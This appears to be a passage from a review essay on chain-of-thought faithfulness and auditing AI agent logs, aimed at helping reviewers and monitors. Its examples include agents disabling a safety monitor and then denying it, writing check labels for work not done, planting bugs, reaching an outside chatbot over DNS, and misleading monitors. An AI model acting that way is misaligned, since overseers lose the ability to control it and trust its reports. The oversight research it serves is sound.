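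These tasks test whether a step follows from earlier ones, not whether the model used it. A monitor for misbehaviour can also be misled by sound reasoning that draws attention away from what the agent did. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitors can miss misbehaviour when there is little evidence of it outside the reasoning. One precaution would be to have a monitor judge the actions before and after it reads the reasoning, and to have a person review cases where the two judgements differ.

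### The case against treating reasoning text as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that reasoning text is not enough to explain a model's output unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer, so replacing it with its opposite should make a difference.
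- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the reasoning and not from some other motive.
- **Completeness.** The text discloses every critical cause, though not every small calculation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

They then collect evidence that models break these conditions, including the low rates at which models mention planted hints. In one of their examples, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It wrongly writes that the third side is 16, but later adds the correct length, 13, without writing down the correction, and gets the right total of 30. A person who followed the written steps would get 33.

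Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect such gaps: a Transformer does many calculations in parallel and can often reach an answer by several routes at the same time, while a paragraph describes one route at a time. They think the mismatch could persist as models grow, though much of the evidence comes from small models.

The fourth condition, soundness, is the weakest part of Barez and colleagues' argument, which works just as well without it. An accurate account of bad reasoning is still faithful. They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required because a model can reason incorrectly.

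A survey of 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 supports the claim that people trust models' written reasoning too much. GPT-4o classified excerpts from each paper. In 21.7 per cent of the papers, a method or safety argument relied on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40 per cent for medical papers, but that is only 14 of 35. The survey measures what researchers assumed in their papers, not how doctors or engineers use the systems.

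An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A model might recognise a disease from a similar case in its training data and then give the textbook reasons for the diagnosis, which a doctor can check against the patient. Barez and colleagues accept this, but warn that such an explanation encourages too much trust and can hide a systematic error in how the model actually reached its answer.

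Another reply is that a monitor needs only some sign of trouble, which is why Korbak and colleagues recommend reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods. Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using reasoning text for communication and monitoring, so the two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A suspicious sentence can justify an investigation even if the text omits much else, but people need evidence that the text omits nothing important before they call it an explanation.

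A third objection is that people rationalise too, so the standard is unfair to models. Barez and colleagues reply in part that in critical fields others can check a person's account against direct evidence such as official documents, while people often use a chain of thought without such a check. Prompt chains and agents do leave such evidence, because software records their inputs and tool calls, and a developer can rerun a step. The record a reviewer needs depends on how the log misleads.

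### A label that promises work the step did not do

Suppose a chain that reviews medical trials has a step called "Check random assignment", which receives only a trial's abstract. The abstract doesn't describe how the researchers assigned patients, but the step still outputs "Patients were assigned at random. Low risk of bias." A reviewer reading the log sees a sensible entry where they expect one, even though no check took place.

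A reviewer can check the call's input and tool calls in a minute to see whether the step had the relevant passage. If the input contains the passage, the reviewer can replace it with one that says patients were assigned by birthday, which is not random, and rerun the step. If the step still returns "low risk", it did not use the passage.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a label of this sort, "careful examination of the constraints," within a single chain of thought on the Putnam problem. Mittal and Arike's judges rated solutions highly even with most of the middle steps missing, so a second model may not notice the gap.

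### A summary in place of the reasoning

A model might write in its raw reasoning, "The user thinks The Shins are the older band, so 1996 sounds right." A summary could reduce this to "Compared the founding dates of the two bands." That is true, but it omits something a reviewer would want to know, which is that the model used the user's belief to judge the date.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a summary were right 56.2 per cent of the time, and those who saw the full text were right 60.4 per cent of the time. This small difference varied with what people knew. Those who thought they might solve the problem given time were right 51.8 per cent of the time with the summary and 61.7 per cent with the full text. Those who already knew the answer were more accurate with the summary, probably because they needed only a quick comparison with their own solution.

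Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend publishing the raw text. The forum, an industry body, expects that publication would pressure developers to "sanitize" the reasoning for the public, which could make it less faithful. The concern is reasonable, given what happens when training penalises the text. But without the raw text, outsiders depend on the developer to compare the summary with the original. Without the developer's help, a user can remove the remark about The Shins, ask the question several more times and see whether the answer changes.

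### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An agent is tidying a company's files. It copies the customer records into a working folder to remove duplicates. Later it moves the folder to a shared drive to save space. The next day it creates a public link to the folder because a contractor needs an instruction manual that is also in there. A person who reviews each request separately has no reason to refuse any of them, but after the third, anyone with the link can read the customer records.

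Every line in this log is true, and the agent need not have planned anything. The harm comes from the combination of steps, so describing each step better wouldn't reveal it. A list of who can open which files after the agent finishes would reveal it, and so would a history of the customer records, which brings together three entries that may be hundreds of lines apart in the agent's log. A trial run on a copy of the files would reveal the problem before it did any damage.

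AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists detecting an "unsanctioned strategy" as one purpose of monitoring, along with detecting mistakes and unauthorised actions. A reviewer can recognise a strategy only by looking at several actions together, so developers who send each step to a separate reviewer, human or model, also need someone to look at the whole sequence.

### An agent's false account of its actions

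Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a company's test runs. A safety monitor is slowing them down, so the agent turns it off. When a supervisor asks about this later, the agent denies having changed the monitoring. Someone who reads only that reply will conclude that the monitor is still on.

A false report doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A model generates an account of its actions the same way it generates other text, and the account can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding two numbers by carrying the 1, which it had not done. But deception is a real possibility. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on a UK evaluation in which agents also took unauthorised actions online. Whatever the motive, the reviewer can't rely on the agent's report to establish what happened.

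If an agent changes a monitoring setting and then denies it, the monitoring system's settings history can contradict the denial, provided the agent can't edit that history. The entry would show the time, the old and new settings, and the account that made the change, whatever the agent wrote. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), who works at METR, recommends that developers who regard an agent as a possible adversary treat its transcripts, reasoning and outputs as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display them as critical security infrastructure. Rein adds that current AIs still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour. The agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in other logs.

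### A log too long to read

An agent that works through the night might take 2,000 recorded actions. Levy and colleagues' participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question about a short piece of school mathematics. At that pace, a person would need 29 hours to go through the agent's log once, and few people would try. Not all of the nine experienced users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they read reasoning text at least sometimes. So the log can accurately record that the agent disabled a failing test without anyone seeing that line.

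A model can read all 2,000 entries, but if it wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of sound steps, as o4-mini did in the mathematics experiment, it would raise about 200 false alarms in one night. A person can instead start from the effects of the agent's actions. The code's version history lists every changed file, including the disabled test, and network and permission records show what the agent contacted and what access it gained. Running the original tests again, outside the agent's control, would show whether the program works. The person can then read the reasoning around the few actions that had important effects.

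The reasoning is still worth searching because it sometimes contains plain statements of things that would be hard to find in the work itself. OpenAI gives the example of an agent planting a bug in 10,000 lines of new code, which a reviewer could easily miss without a remark in the reasoning. People also have to act in time on what they find. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
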